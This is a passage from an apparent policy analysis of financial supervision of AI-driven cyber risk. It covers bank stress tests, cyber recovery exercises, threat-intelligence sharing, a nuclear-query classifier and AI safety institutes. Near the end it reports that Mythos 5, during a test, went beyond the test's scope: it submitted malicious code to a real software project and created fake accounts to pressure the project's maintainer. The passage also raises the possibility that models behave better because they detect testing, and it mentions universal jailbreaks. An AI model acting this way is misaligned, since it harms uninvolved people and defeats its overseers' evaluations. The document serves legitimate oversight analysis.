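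The Federal Reserve (2025) nonetheless proposed in October 2025 to publish each model's equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations every year, and to invite comments on the scenarios before each test. In a supporting statement, the Federal Reserve (2025) argued that openness would make the test fairer and that outsiders' comments would improve the models. Barr (2025), one of its governors, objected in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that banks would game the test and that it would provide "illusory comfort".

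The Board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr cast the only vote against, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The public will be able to comment each year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. From 2028, the Federal Reserve will set a bank's capital buffer using the average of its last two stress test results. It chose 2028 so that the average would include only results from models the public had commented on. It expects the yearly swings in capital requirements to shrink by about half, with little change in their overall level. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks, and the worse result will count.

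The 2026 test is early but weak evidence of how openness works. The Federal Reserve published the scenarios in draft in October 2025 and in final form in February. According to Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, the June results showed the largest banks' total capital falling by less than in any test since the 2020 reforms. Gaming would produce that result, but so would a milder scenario or healthier banks. The Board left the banks' capital buffers at their old levels, so the test had no effect on them. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, dissented from that decision too, because he wanted buffers based on banks' latest risks.

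### Rehearsing a cyber attack

Cyber stress tests mostly assess whether a bank can restore its services and how long this would take. They differ from penetration tests based on threat intelligence, in which hired hackers try to break into a bank's live systems.

In 2024 the European Central Bank gave 109 banks the same scenario, in which an attack had got past all their defences and damaged the databases of their core systems. The ECB avoided an argument about how likely such an attack was by assuming it had already succeeded. Every bank answered a questionnaire and supplied documents about how it would respond. The ECB also required 28 of them to carry out an actual recovery of their IT systems and show that it had worked, and its supervisors visited those 28. The recovery exercises provided much better evidence than the questionnaires, since a bank can easily overestimate a plan it has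 never tried.

The ECB concluded in July 2024 that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. Among other things, it wanted banks to plan for a wide enough range of attacks, meet their own recovery time targets and properly assess their dependence on critical suppliers. It also wanted them to estimate the losses from an attack adequately. That criticism raises doubts about the method itself, because a supervisor can't get a reliable total by adding up poor estimates.

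The ECB used the findings in its regular assessment of each bank but did not directly set extra capital requirements based on the results. When it wrote to banks about AI in July 2026, it was still telling them to deal with weaknesses found in this test, so an exercise can evidently find a weakness without getting a bank to fix it promptly.

In the Bank of England's 2022 test of retail payments, a group of volunteer firms worked through a scenario in which an attack had corrupted their data, so they could not trust their own records. The Bank generally wants firms to be able to complete important payments by the end of the day they are due. The exercise showed how hard this could be, because a firm that restarts before checking its records may send wrong payments to other banks and spread the damage. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee accepted that, in some cases of corrupted data, rushing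 to meet the deadline could do more harm than missing it.

In that exercise, the supervisor changed its view of its own standard because of what the firms knew about controls. If it had only sent out a warning and a deadline, it might have learned this during a real attack instead.

### Scenarios for frontier AI

In its July 2026 assessment, the ESRB described three hypothetical scenarios in which frontier AI harms the EU's financial system. In the mildest, criminals obtain capable models and attack smaller banks, cryptocurrency businesses and other firms that are easy to rob. Most banks suffer only minor losses, though the authorities have to wind up or rescue one of them. Several cryptocurrency firms lose large amounts of data, and some go bankrupt. The attacks remain separate and local, but nervous customers of small banks move their money to large ones. Credit rating agencies then downgrade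 small banks, which raises their borrowing costs.

In the most severe scenario, a hostile state obtains a fully working model. Intelligence agencies learn of this but wrongly conclude that the state will use it mainly against military and energy targets. The state instead breaks into the systems that process payments and settle trades for the whole financial sector, and prepares a disinformation campaign to frighten the public. When it can no longer hide this, it attacks all these systems at once and leaks the model to criminals and activists, who join the attack. Backup arrangements are inadequate, and the damage to the financial sector is severe and lasting.

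The ESRB intends these stories to help people discuss how the harm could spread, and warns against reading them as forecasts. They come "without any implied likelihood", do not cover every possibility and do not provide an "authoritative ladder of escalation".

The intelligence failure in the severe story is useful because an overseer writing a scenario could easily assume that its own warnings would be correct and timely. Banks would then rehearse only for attacks they had been warned about.

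The ESRB's stories do not specify which systems fail or for how long, so a bank could not use them to calculate its losses. A supervisor could add those details. For example, it could tell each bank that the main system for settling trades is down for three days, that the last day's records are unreliable, and that thousands of social media posts falsely claim the bank has run out of money. It could then ask how the bank would pay its customers, which suppliers it would call and how much cash it would need. The answers might reveal that several banks were counting on the same supplier or the same source of emergency cash.

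In January 2026, before Mythos existed, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for waiting to see what AI would do. Its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, recommended that the Bank of England and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests so that firms would be better prepared for a market shock caused by AI.

Testing for such a shock requires a different scenario from testing for a cyber attack. In one version, many firms' trading systems react to the same news in the same way and all try to sell at once. Even a bank with perfect cyber security could lose heavily. A supervisor would have to ask which AI models firms rely on and what those models would do as prices fell. APRA found in 2025 that some firms could not always say which model they depended on, so many of the first answers might be poor, but a list of the firms that could not answer would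 still be useful.

In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August, Andrew Bailey called for preparation against more severe cyber attacks. Bailey is the governor of the Bank of England and was writing as chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors threats to the financial system. According to Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, he urged firms and authorities to prepare for disruption that hits several firms or a shared supplier at once. He also wanted firms to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", meaning to rebuild them on empty machines.

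This is much harder than the usual recovery exercise, in which a bank switches to a second site that still works. If the attacker has damaged both sites, the bank has to reinstall everything in the right order, using copies of software and data it is sure are clean. It may also need its login system to reach the instructions for rebuilding that system. Engineers are more likely to discover this sort of problem by trying to rebuild than by filling in a questionnaire.

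The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* points out that the Financial Stability Board cannot compel anyone, so the letter's effect depends on national authorities. A national supervisor can act on the request by making banks rebuild a few important systems and comparing how long they took.

### Preparing for the test and neglecting the rest

Critics of stress tests worry that banks will prepare for the published scenario and neglect other dangers. Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, dismissed a version of this worry in 2017. Money and Banking's *Ensuring Stress Tests Remain Effective* quotes him as saying that if banks know the rules, "they will comply with the rules".

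Quarles's answer is reasonable if the preparation is useful in itself. A bank that learns to rebuild its systems from empty machines will be safer against almost any destructive attack, including attacks that weren't in any scenario. The answer is much less reasonable if a bank can pass with a narrow change that doesn't make it safer, such as swapping one type of loan for another whose risk the model underrates.

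Cyber tests can also encourage narrow preparation. Suppose each bank has 20 important systems and enough engineers to rehearse the recovery of five of them each year. If the supervisor announces in January that it will test the payments system, every bank will rehearse payments and pass, and the supervisor will learn nothing about the other 19. If the supervisor picks a system at random for each bank on the morning of the test, about a quarter of the banks will pass, which is a fair picture of how ready they are. The supervisor could also make vital systems more likely to be picked, so that banks would rehearse those first.

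Surprise tests have drawbacks. A rushed recovery exercise can interrupt real services, and banks will complain that their tests were unequal. More importantly, an overseer that knows of a new danger wants banks to hear about it, and they learn nothing from a secret scenario until the day of the test. The supervisor can get most of the benefits of both surprise and early warning by publishing the danger and withholding the details. It could tell banks in January that an attacker with a frontier model may destroy both a system and its backup, and wait until the test to say which system.

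A supervisor can also avoid giving every bank the same scenario. ECB Banking Supervision's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* describes a thematic stress test for 2026 that examines geopolitical risk through scenarios specific to each institution. The same approach would work for cyber attacks: a supervisor could ask each bank what would have to fail for it to be unable to pay customers for a week. The bank's engineers are best placed to answer, and the bank cannot prepare for a scenario it has to invent. But the answers are harder to compare and add up, and a bank may leave out a danger it has never heard of. A sensible programme would therefore use both a common scenario, to find shared weaknesses such as the overbooked backup company, and separate ones that change from year to year.

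Lower stakes would reduce the temptation to game a test. Feldberg and Metrick (2019), in *Stress Tests and Policy*, recommend that outside a crisis supervisors use severe scenarios to learn about emerging risks and be wary of forcing banks to change their capital quickly. According to 鲍, Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, similarly argues that supervisors should use the American tests to find weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and get problems fixed, and stop relying on them to set capital.

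This advice suits cyber tests particularly well, because a bank that expects punishment for a failed recovery has an incentive to choose an easy exercise. The supervisor can be lenient about the first failure but strict about whether the bank has fixed the problem by the next test.

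## Sharing threat intelligence

Even after rehearsing for an attack, a bank still has to recognise a real one. Threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they use, helps it do so. Security agencies have some of this information before any bank does. But attackers leave most of their traces on the computers of the firms they attack, so an overseer has to persuade firms to share information before it has much to share with them.

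### What there is to share

The simplest threat intelligence is a sign of an attack, such as an internet address that an intruder uses or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Attackers can change an address in minutes, so these signs soon go out of date. Crisanto and colleagues cite figures from the security company CrowdStrike that in 2025 criminals took 29 minutes on average to move from the first computer they entered to others on the network. A weekly bulletin would be too slow, so defenders' computers often exchange these signs automatically. A leak does fairly little harm, because the attacker learns only that they need to change address.

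Attackers' methods change more slowly. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, keeps a public catalogue called ATT&CK that sorts methods by their purpose, such as getting in, stealing passwords or copying data out. Anthropic used it to sort 13,873 actions by 832 malicious accounts it had banned into 482 techniques. The most common purpose was to avoid detection by weakening a victim's security controls. A bank can prepare for these methods without knowing who used them, so publishing them is usually safe. But the catalogue lists individual techniques and does not yet cover an AI system that runs a whole attack by itself.

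Unpatched vulnerabilities need the most care, because a criminal who gets a full description may be able to use it at once. The software's maker needs all the details to write a patch, but a bank that runs the software mainly needs to know which product is affected and how to shield it until the patch is ready. Once a patch exists, publicity usually does more good than harm, which is why CISA can publish its list of flaws that attackers are already using.

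Strategic forecasts, such as the Five Eyes agencies' warning in June about the coming months, are for boards deciding how much to spend, and they don't give engineers anything specific to block. Agencies can share a forecast's conclusions with everyone, but often not the secret evidence behind them.

An overseer is most likely to be ahead of firms in forecasting and least likely in detecting attacks, whose signs firms see first on their own machines.

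### Why firms keep quiet

Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modelled firms' incentives in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). They found that sharing lets each firm reach the same level of security for less money, but that each firm would rather receive information than give it.

Suppose two banks each need £12 million worth of security research, and each can use half of what the other discovers. If both share, each saves £4 million by spending £8 million and getting the rest from the other. But a bank saves even more if it keeps its research to itself while the other shares. The sharing bank then receives nothing and has to spend the full £12 million. Half of that research is useful to the other bank, which needs to spend only £6 million. Both banks can work this out, and sharing also takes lawyers' time and causes some embarrassment. Without some further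 incentive, neither shares and each spends £12 million.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn also found that firms spend less on security when they share information, and that their security can end up better or worse. An overseer that gives banks free intelligence should expect them to do less research of their own. That saves money, but it leaves them exposed if the overseer later stops sharing.

The model underestimates some firms' willingness to share. Large Australian firms arranged workshops for less advanced ones in 2026, though no rule required it. A bank has some interest in its rivals' security when they all use the same payment system, and a security team that helps others can expect help in return. Firms probably share most readily when disclosure does them little harm and does not make them look careless. A bank that discloses an unrepaired flaw in its own systems risks both harm and embarrassment.

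### The danger of a leak

An overseer has a different reason to keep quiet, which is that any firm it tells may leak. Even where it has a duty to warn, it still has to decide how many firms should receive the details of an unpatched vulnerability. If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is

1 − 0.995^*n*

If each recipient independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one of five firms leaks it is 2.5%. Five is the number of banks whose heads went to the Treasury in April. The chance rises to 42% for 110 firms, about as many as the banks that took part in the European Central Bank's 2024 cyber test, and to 85% for 380, roughly the number of organisations at the Australian roundtables. A secret shared with enough recipients will therefore probably leak, even if each of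 them is very careful.

A leak matters less if attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway. The table compares a flaw that attackers would never find on their own with one they have an 80% chance of finding before the patch arrives.

| Firms told | Chance attackers get a flaw they would never find alone | Chance attackers get a flaw they would find 80% of the time | Increase from telling, in the second case |
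|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 80% | None |
| 5 | 2.5% | 80.5% | 0.5 percentage points |
| 110 | 42% | 88.5% | 8.5 percentage points |
| 380 | 85% | 97% | 17 percentage points |

The overseer also has to count how much a warning reduces losses. Suppose 110 similar banks use the software. If attackers get the flaw before the patch is ready, each unwarned bank loses £10 million, while a warned bank loses only £4 million because it can disconnect the affected system or watch it closely. If attackers have a 10% chance of finding the flaw themselves, the expected loss is £110 million if the overseer keeps quiet and £212 million if it tells every bank, so it should keep quiet. If their chance is 80%, the expected loss is £880 million if it keeps quiet and £389 million if it tells every bank, so it should tell them. The expected losses are equal when the chance is about 22%.

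Telling only five of these banks achieves little at any of these odds, since the other 105 stay unprotected. Telling only a few parties makes sense when they can protect everyone else, as the software's maker can by writing a patch.

The overseer can also share less detail. If it names the product but does not describe the flaw, a leak might give attackers only a one-in-four chance of finding the flaw. Provided the banks can still protect themselves, telling all 110 costs £86 million, which is less than telling none, even when attackers have only a 10% chance of finding the flaw without a leak.

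These calculations treat leaks as independent. If many of the banks use the same email provider, several might leak together, and the chance of at least one leak would be lower than the formula gives. The chance that attackers find the flaw themselves is harder to estimate, and AI has made past experience a poor guide to it. Mythos reportedly found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Before April, an overseer could have expected such a flaw to stay hidden for another year. But freely downloadable models are now only months behind the leading closed ones. An overseer that learns of a flaw from a frontier model could therefore tell only the software's maker at first, and set a date a few months later for warning banks even if no patch is ready.

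### Tests built on real intelligence

The Bank of England's CBEST scheme, launched in 2014, uses threat intelligence to test banks' cyber defences. A specialist company works out who would want to attack a particular bank and how they would do it. Hired hackers then imitate those attackers against the bank's live systems, and only a few of its staff know it is a test. Afterwards the bank agrees a repair plan with its supervisor.

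The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. It allows a national authority to supply a general description of the threats to its financial sector, which the specialist company adapts to the bank being tested. EU law now requires the most important financial firms to undergo such tests, normally at least once every three years.

Testers can stage an attack based on the intelligence without the bank having to receive it in raw form. A board that doubts a written warning will also find it hard to dismiss a tester who has reached the payments system. Like a stress scenario, the test draws on the bank's own exposure and controls.

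The Bank of England publishes weaknesses that recur in CBEST tests without naming the banks. Many are basic, such as poor control over passwords and access rights. The tests evidently find real faults, but it is much less clear whether banks suffer fewer breaches as a result. Authorities pick the most important banks for testing, and attackers probably pick them too, so comparing tested banks with untested ones would show little about the tests' effect.

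Three years is also a long time between tests. The length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete would grow about 200-fold in that time at the doubling rate the AI Security Institute estimated in February. Even if growth were much slower, the last test's assumptions about what attackers can do would be badly out of date.

### The American exchange

In 2016 CISA opened a free exchange called Automated Indicator Sharing. Members' computers send it signs of attack and defensive measures, and it passes them on to other members within moments. Automatic sharing suits this kind of intelligence well, but *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that the exchange had lost most of its members.

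| Year | Members | Signs of attack and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mostly because one federal agency that had supplied about nine million items stopped sharing in 2022. According to The Record, an earlier report by the inspector general blamed the loss of members partly on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that contribute data.

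The 2024 recovery also depended on a single contributor, a private cyber security platform that joined in March and added more than four million items to each of the exchange's two main collections. Without those items, the 2024 total would have been 2.3 million at most. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's model predicts roughly this pattern, in which most members use what a few contribute.

Volume is a poor measure of the exchange's success, because a million addresses that attackers have abandoned may be less useful than a single current one. The inspector general asked 135 members for their views on the exchange, and only ten replied. Those it interviewed found the exchange useful, but members who had lost interest were probably less likely to answer. The exchange costs about $1 million a month to run, and nobody has shown how many attacks it has stopped.

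### The law that protects firms that share

American firms share threat intelligence partly because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives them legal protection. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) lists the Act's protections against lawsuits over sharing, antitrust claims against firms that work together on security, and regulatory enforcement based on what a firm has shared.

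The Act lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress has since revived it for short periods, mostly through temporary funding laws. In September, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the latest extension, which runs to 11 December 2026. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on 1 November to adopt the House version, arguing that AI has made fast sharing more urgent.

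Hardly anyone in the dispute objects to sharing. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long renewal only if Congress also bars the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, whose Cyber Threat Alliance helps companies exchange intelligence, says he has not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term law, though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. He also wants Congress to update the Act for AI, for example by covering distillation attacks, which copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

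Daniel's observation is some evidence that the Act matters less than the business groups suggest. But his members had already chosen to share, and had contracts and habits that would continue through a lapse. Firms that have not started sharing are the most likely to need legal protection. One Senate bill would have retroactively protected sharing during the 2025 lapse, but a cautious lawyer would not rely on Congress doing that each time.

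### What competition law allows

Because banks are competitors, competition law restricts what they may tell each other or agree on. The 2015 Act lets them share signs of attack and defensive measures for security purposes, but it does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, or the sharing of cost information, customer lists or future competitive plans.

Ten banks are allowed to tell each other that a supplier's software has a dangerous flaw. If they then agree not to buy from that supplier, a court could treat the agreement as a boycott, even if each bank would sensibly have made that decision alone. Sharing information about what a protection costs is also awkward. Other banks would find it among the most useful control knowledge, but a lawyer may worry that it counts as competitors exchanging cost information. An overseer can avoid some of these problems by collecting the figures itself and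 publishing an average.

EU law lets financial firms share threat intelligence within trusted groups, but the groups must still follow competition guidelines. American competition authorities said in 2014, before the Act, that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. If the Act lapses again, ordinary sharing will probably remain lawful, but firms will have less assurance that it is.

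### The arrangements of 2026

On 14 July 2026, the United States launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software flaws found by AI, under an executive order of 2 June. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it. AI developers and critical infrastructure operators can report flaws voluntarily. Gold Eagle checks the reports, removes duplicates and decides which are most urgent. It passes confirmed flaws to software makers through an existing disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University, and is also meant to inform agencies and infrastructure companies about repairs.

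If 20 banks run similar models over the same free software, they may each report the same flaw. Removing duplicates saves a volunteer who maintains that software from having to read all 20 reports. Sorting flaws by urgency also addresses the British finding that engineers' time is now scarcer than knowledge of flaws. But Gold Eagle can only coordinate repairs, not order a company to make them, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out.

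At the launch, the administration had not specified who would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, though a store of unpatched flaws is an obvious target. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cyber security lawyer's warning that banks could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits by submitting flaws. The Treasury, which helps manage Gold Eagle, is also the parent department of the OCC, a bank supervisor. The 2015 Act should remove some of the legal risk while it is in force, but Wiley Rein advises firms that are unsure whether it fully covers Gold Eagle to consult lawyers and check the contract terms for participants. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* concludes that the scheme's success depends on whether industry trusts it enough to share information.

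The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had started to receive and rank flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before", but gave no count of flaws received or repaired. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, experts interviewed by Geller (2026) called the government's promises overblown, though they thought the scheme could help organisations decide what to repair first. A useful test would be to compare how long users wait for a patch after a flaw is reported to Gold Eagle with how long they wait when it is reported directly to the maker.

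Financial authorities elsewhere set up or used groups that mostly exchange less dangerous information. The details of the four groups outside America in the table below come from Crisanto and colleagues, writing in September.

| Arrangement | What it shares | Who takes part | Results reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle, United States | AI-discovered flaws, their urgency and their repairs | Three federal departments or agencies, AI developers, software makers, infrastructure companies | Has begun receiving flaws; no figures at launch |
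| Task Force on AI-Driven Cyber Risks, Hong Kong | Current threat intelligence | The Hong Kong Monetary Authority with public and private experts | None |
| Task force with the banks' association, Singapore | Ways to use AI in cyber security, and guidance on detecting and answering attacks | The Monetary Authority of Singapore and banks | None |
| Public-private working group, Japan | A common understanding of the threat | The Financial Services Agency, the central bank, other agencies, financial and technology firms | None |
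| Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance on governance, protection and response | Financial firms, the Bank of England, Treasury, FCA and National Cyber Security Centre | Published guidance and a webinar in June |

The Hong Kong authority is also working with banks on a new test of how well they respond to and recover from an attack. Published guidance shows that the British group has done some work, but it doesn't show that this work has made banks safer.

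The British group aims to include at least 14 financial firms, among them four retail banks and two insurers. Under the earlier assumption about leaks, telling 14 firms about an unpatched flaw would carry a 7% risk of a leak, so the group could handle fairly sensitive material. But small lenders, which probably have the most to learn, would not be members. A sensible arrangement would let the group see the details and publish advice for everyone else.

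In Australia, APRA encouraged organisations with early access to frontier models to share what they learned with their peers. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's result suggests that encouragement alone will produce too little sharing. Developers could go further by making sharing a condition of early access.

### Passing on a nuclear secret as a test

Governments sometimes share secrets with companies by vetting individual employees. In 2024, CISA maintained 1,991 active security clearances for people in the private sector. But a cleared employee who learns of a danger may be unable to explain it to the engineers who have to deal with it.

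The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after America's nuclear weapons, found another way to share threat intelligence when it worked with Anthropic. The NNSA knows which questions might come from somebody trying to build a bomb, but it couldn't simply hand over the knowledge behind that judgement because some of it is classified. Anthropic couldn't simply hand over what people ask its model, Claude, because it has to protect their privacy.

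They built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic describes the steps:

1. NNSA staff spent a year trying to draw dangerous nuclear information out of Claude in a secure environment.
2. They used what they learned to write a list of warning signs that separate weapons questions from questions about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
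3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic invented test questions, using examples from the NNSA, so that no real user's conversation had to leave the company.
5. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the questions correctly, and Anthropic improved it and repeated the test.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous questions and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. By the time Anthropic announced the work in August 2025, it had started using the classifier on a limited share of Claude's conversations, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

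The classifier raised no false alarms, but the test included too few harmless questions to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number of test questions as just over 300. Anthropic's percentages imply that about 73% of them were dangerous, so only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless questions would make no mistakes on 80 of them almost half the time.

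Even a 1% false-alarm rate would matter in real use, because dangerous questions are rare. If ten of every 10,000 conversations about nuclear subjects were dangerous, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them and also flag about 100 harmless ones, so roughly ten of every eleven alarms would be false. After Anthropic deployed the classifier, events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, and it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running, which is better evidence than the invented questions but not a count of real misuse.

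Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. The objection is serious, because Anthropic's account does not measure how much Claude could have helped a bomb-maker without the classifier. But a model might help someone combine and understand public information, and a person who asks dangerous questions may be worth noticing even if the answers are poor. The test results cannot settle the disagreement, because they measure only how well the classifier recognises such questions.

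The method seems sound. With the Data Encryption Standard, the National Security Agency helped protect banks from a secret attack, but outsiders had no good way to check its work. Anthropic, by contrast, could test its classifier repeatedly and have the National Nuclear Security Administration check the results. The company planned to share the approach with other developers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, so that they could build something similar.

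A security agency that learned from an informant how a criminal group moves through bank networks could write a detection rule that recognises the pattern without revealing the informant. Each bank would run the rule on its own systems, without sharing its customers' data. But anyone who obtained a copy of the rule could vary an attack until the rule stopped flagging it. Detection rules would also suit only dangers that leave a recognisable pattern. They would not be enough to help a bank decide whether to spend £50 million on replacing its payments system, because the bank would need to know why the agency is worried.

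## AI safety institutes and the firms that deploy AI

In the nuclear classifier project, a government agency shared what it knew with a developer, which built it into a product. Most of what AI safety institutes learn also goes to developers or to other parts of government. Banks, hospitals and other deployers need many of the same findings but rarely deal with an institute, so they usually learn about tests from summaries based on other summaries.

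### What the two institutes and the AI Office may do

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it has studied more than 30 frontier systems. AISI cannot delay a release, fine anyone or force a developer to hand over a model, but developers give it deeper access than most customers get. It had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview before release, and in July 2026 it tested the later Mythos 5 without the safeguards against hacking that protect Anthropic's public models.

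The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of the Commerce Department. It also relies on voluntary agreements with developers, which let it test some models before release. The president's executive order of June 2026 kept this voluntary approach and, as Crisanto and colleagues note, did not require developers to get a licence or government clearance. But later that month the government imposed an export control on Anthropic's newest models. Developers dealing with CAISI now know that the rest of the government can take such action, so their cooperation may be less voluntary than the agreements suggest.

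The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through outside experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The ESRB points out that the rules apply wherever the developer is based, once its model is on the EU market or people in the EU use its output.

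The AI Office has more power than AISI but less capacity to test. The Commission does not plan to establish an EU evaluation capacity covering cyber security until 2027, according to Crisanto and colleagues. Until then, the office can demand access to a model but may need outside help to learn much from it. Its powers are also of limited use when a developer keeps a model out of Europe, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos.

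### What developers learn from the institutes

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how AISI and CAISI had tested their products. The government testers found weaknesses in security and safeguards that the companies had not known about, and the companies fixed them. A company has little reason to invent faults in its own product, so these accounts are good evidence that outside testers can find weaknesses a developer has missed. But the companies chose what to publish, so we can't reliably estimate from these accounts how often this happens.

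AISI's testers have found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also reports that the time needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes with one generation of models to several hours with a later one. AISI works with developers on safeguards and may deserve some of the credit for the increase, though developers had their own reasons to improve them.

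A newer case began with AISI's own accident in July 2026, when AI agents in a hacking test acted against real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs. AISI (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

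AISI published an incident report on 4 August, and Anthropic then investigated its model's behaviour. Both published their analyses on 23 October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Better training might explain the improvement, or the newer models might have detected that they were being tested.

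Companies that let AI agents write to outside services had as much reason as Anthropic to want this finding, but they had to find the report themselves. AISI does not consider itself mainly responsible for advising such companies. It says it tracks hacking abilities to help governments prepare, then works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which publish advice for businesses.

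### One test on its way to the banks

Many people relayed the result of AISI's April test of Mythos Preview. AISI had published it with several caveats, chiefly that nobody was defending the simulated network and that the testers had told the model to attack. AISI also noted that the model was still improving when it reached the computing limit, which suggests the result was too low.

| Document, 2026 | Main readers | What they learn about the models | What they do not learn |
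|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's post, 13 April | Anyone | Three successes in ten attempts, with the conditions | |
| British joint statement, 15 May | Regulated financial firms | Models already exceed "what a skilled practitioner could achieve" | The results and the conditions |
| ESRB warning, adopted 25 June | Public authorities | Models can carry out "fully automated cyber-attacks on complex systems" | That AISI ran a test, its results and its conditions |
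| ESRB note, July | Public authorities | The latest models can complete every step of AISI's simulated attack | That nobody was defending the network |
| BIS Bulletin by Aldasoro and colleagues, July | Central banks | Scores, success "in some attempts", and estimated costs | That nobody was defending the network |
| European Central Bank (ECB) letter, 7 July | Heads of the banks it supervises directly | Models can find flaws and produce working attacks at "unprecedented speed" | That AISI ran a test, its results and its conditions |
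| Paper by Crisanto and colleagues, September | Supervisors | The results, with most of the conditions | Which OpenAI model AISI tested |

The ESRB's July note made progress look faster than it was. It compared the latest models' best attempts, which completed all the steps, with the average for models from late 2025, which was 34%. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, so the average roughly doubled, which is still a big change. A careful reader could have noticed the mismatch, because an appendix reproduces AISI's chart of averages and ranges. In a footnote, the ESRB repeated AISI's description of the test so closely that it kept the words "we estimate", as though the ESRB itself had estimated how long a human would need.

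In the note, the ESRB wrote that models "are reported to be" able to carry out fully automated attacks, and explained in a footnote that this did not mean the entire attack was autonomous. Its formal warning, *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026), draws on the note but omits both qualifications. A formal warning has to be brief, but this one could have included them in one more clause.

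The meaning of an attack's cost also changed between sources. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that an attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000, assuming it used 100 million tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. That was AISI's limit for a single attempt, and seven of the first ten attempts failed. At that success rate, an attacker who used the full allowance each time would pay about $17,000 to $33,000 per success. Aldasoro and colleagues added that an attack using a cheaper model such as DeepSeek could cost as little as $50 to $100, but they cited no test in which DeepSeek had completed one. Crisanto and colleagues later repeated the figure as the possible cost of a full attack.

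Crisanto and colleagues otherwise reported the test's conditions well, and quoted AISI's statement of what the test proved. But they attributed OpenAI's three successes to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only selected organisations could use. In its post, AISI attributed them to GPT-5.5, which was available to anyone. A bank that relied on the paper might have thought OpenAI's access restrictions were keeping this ability from criminals.

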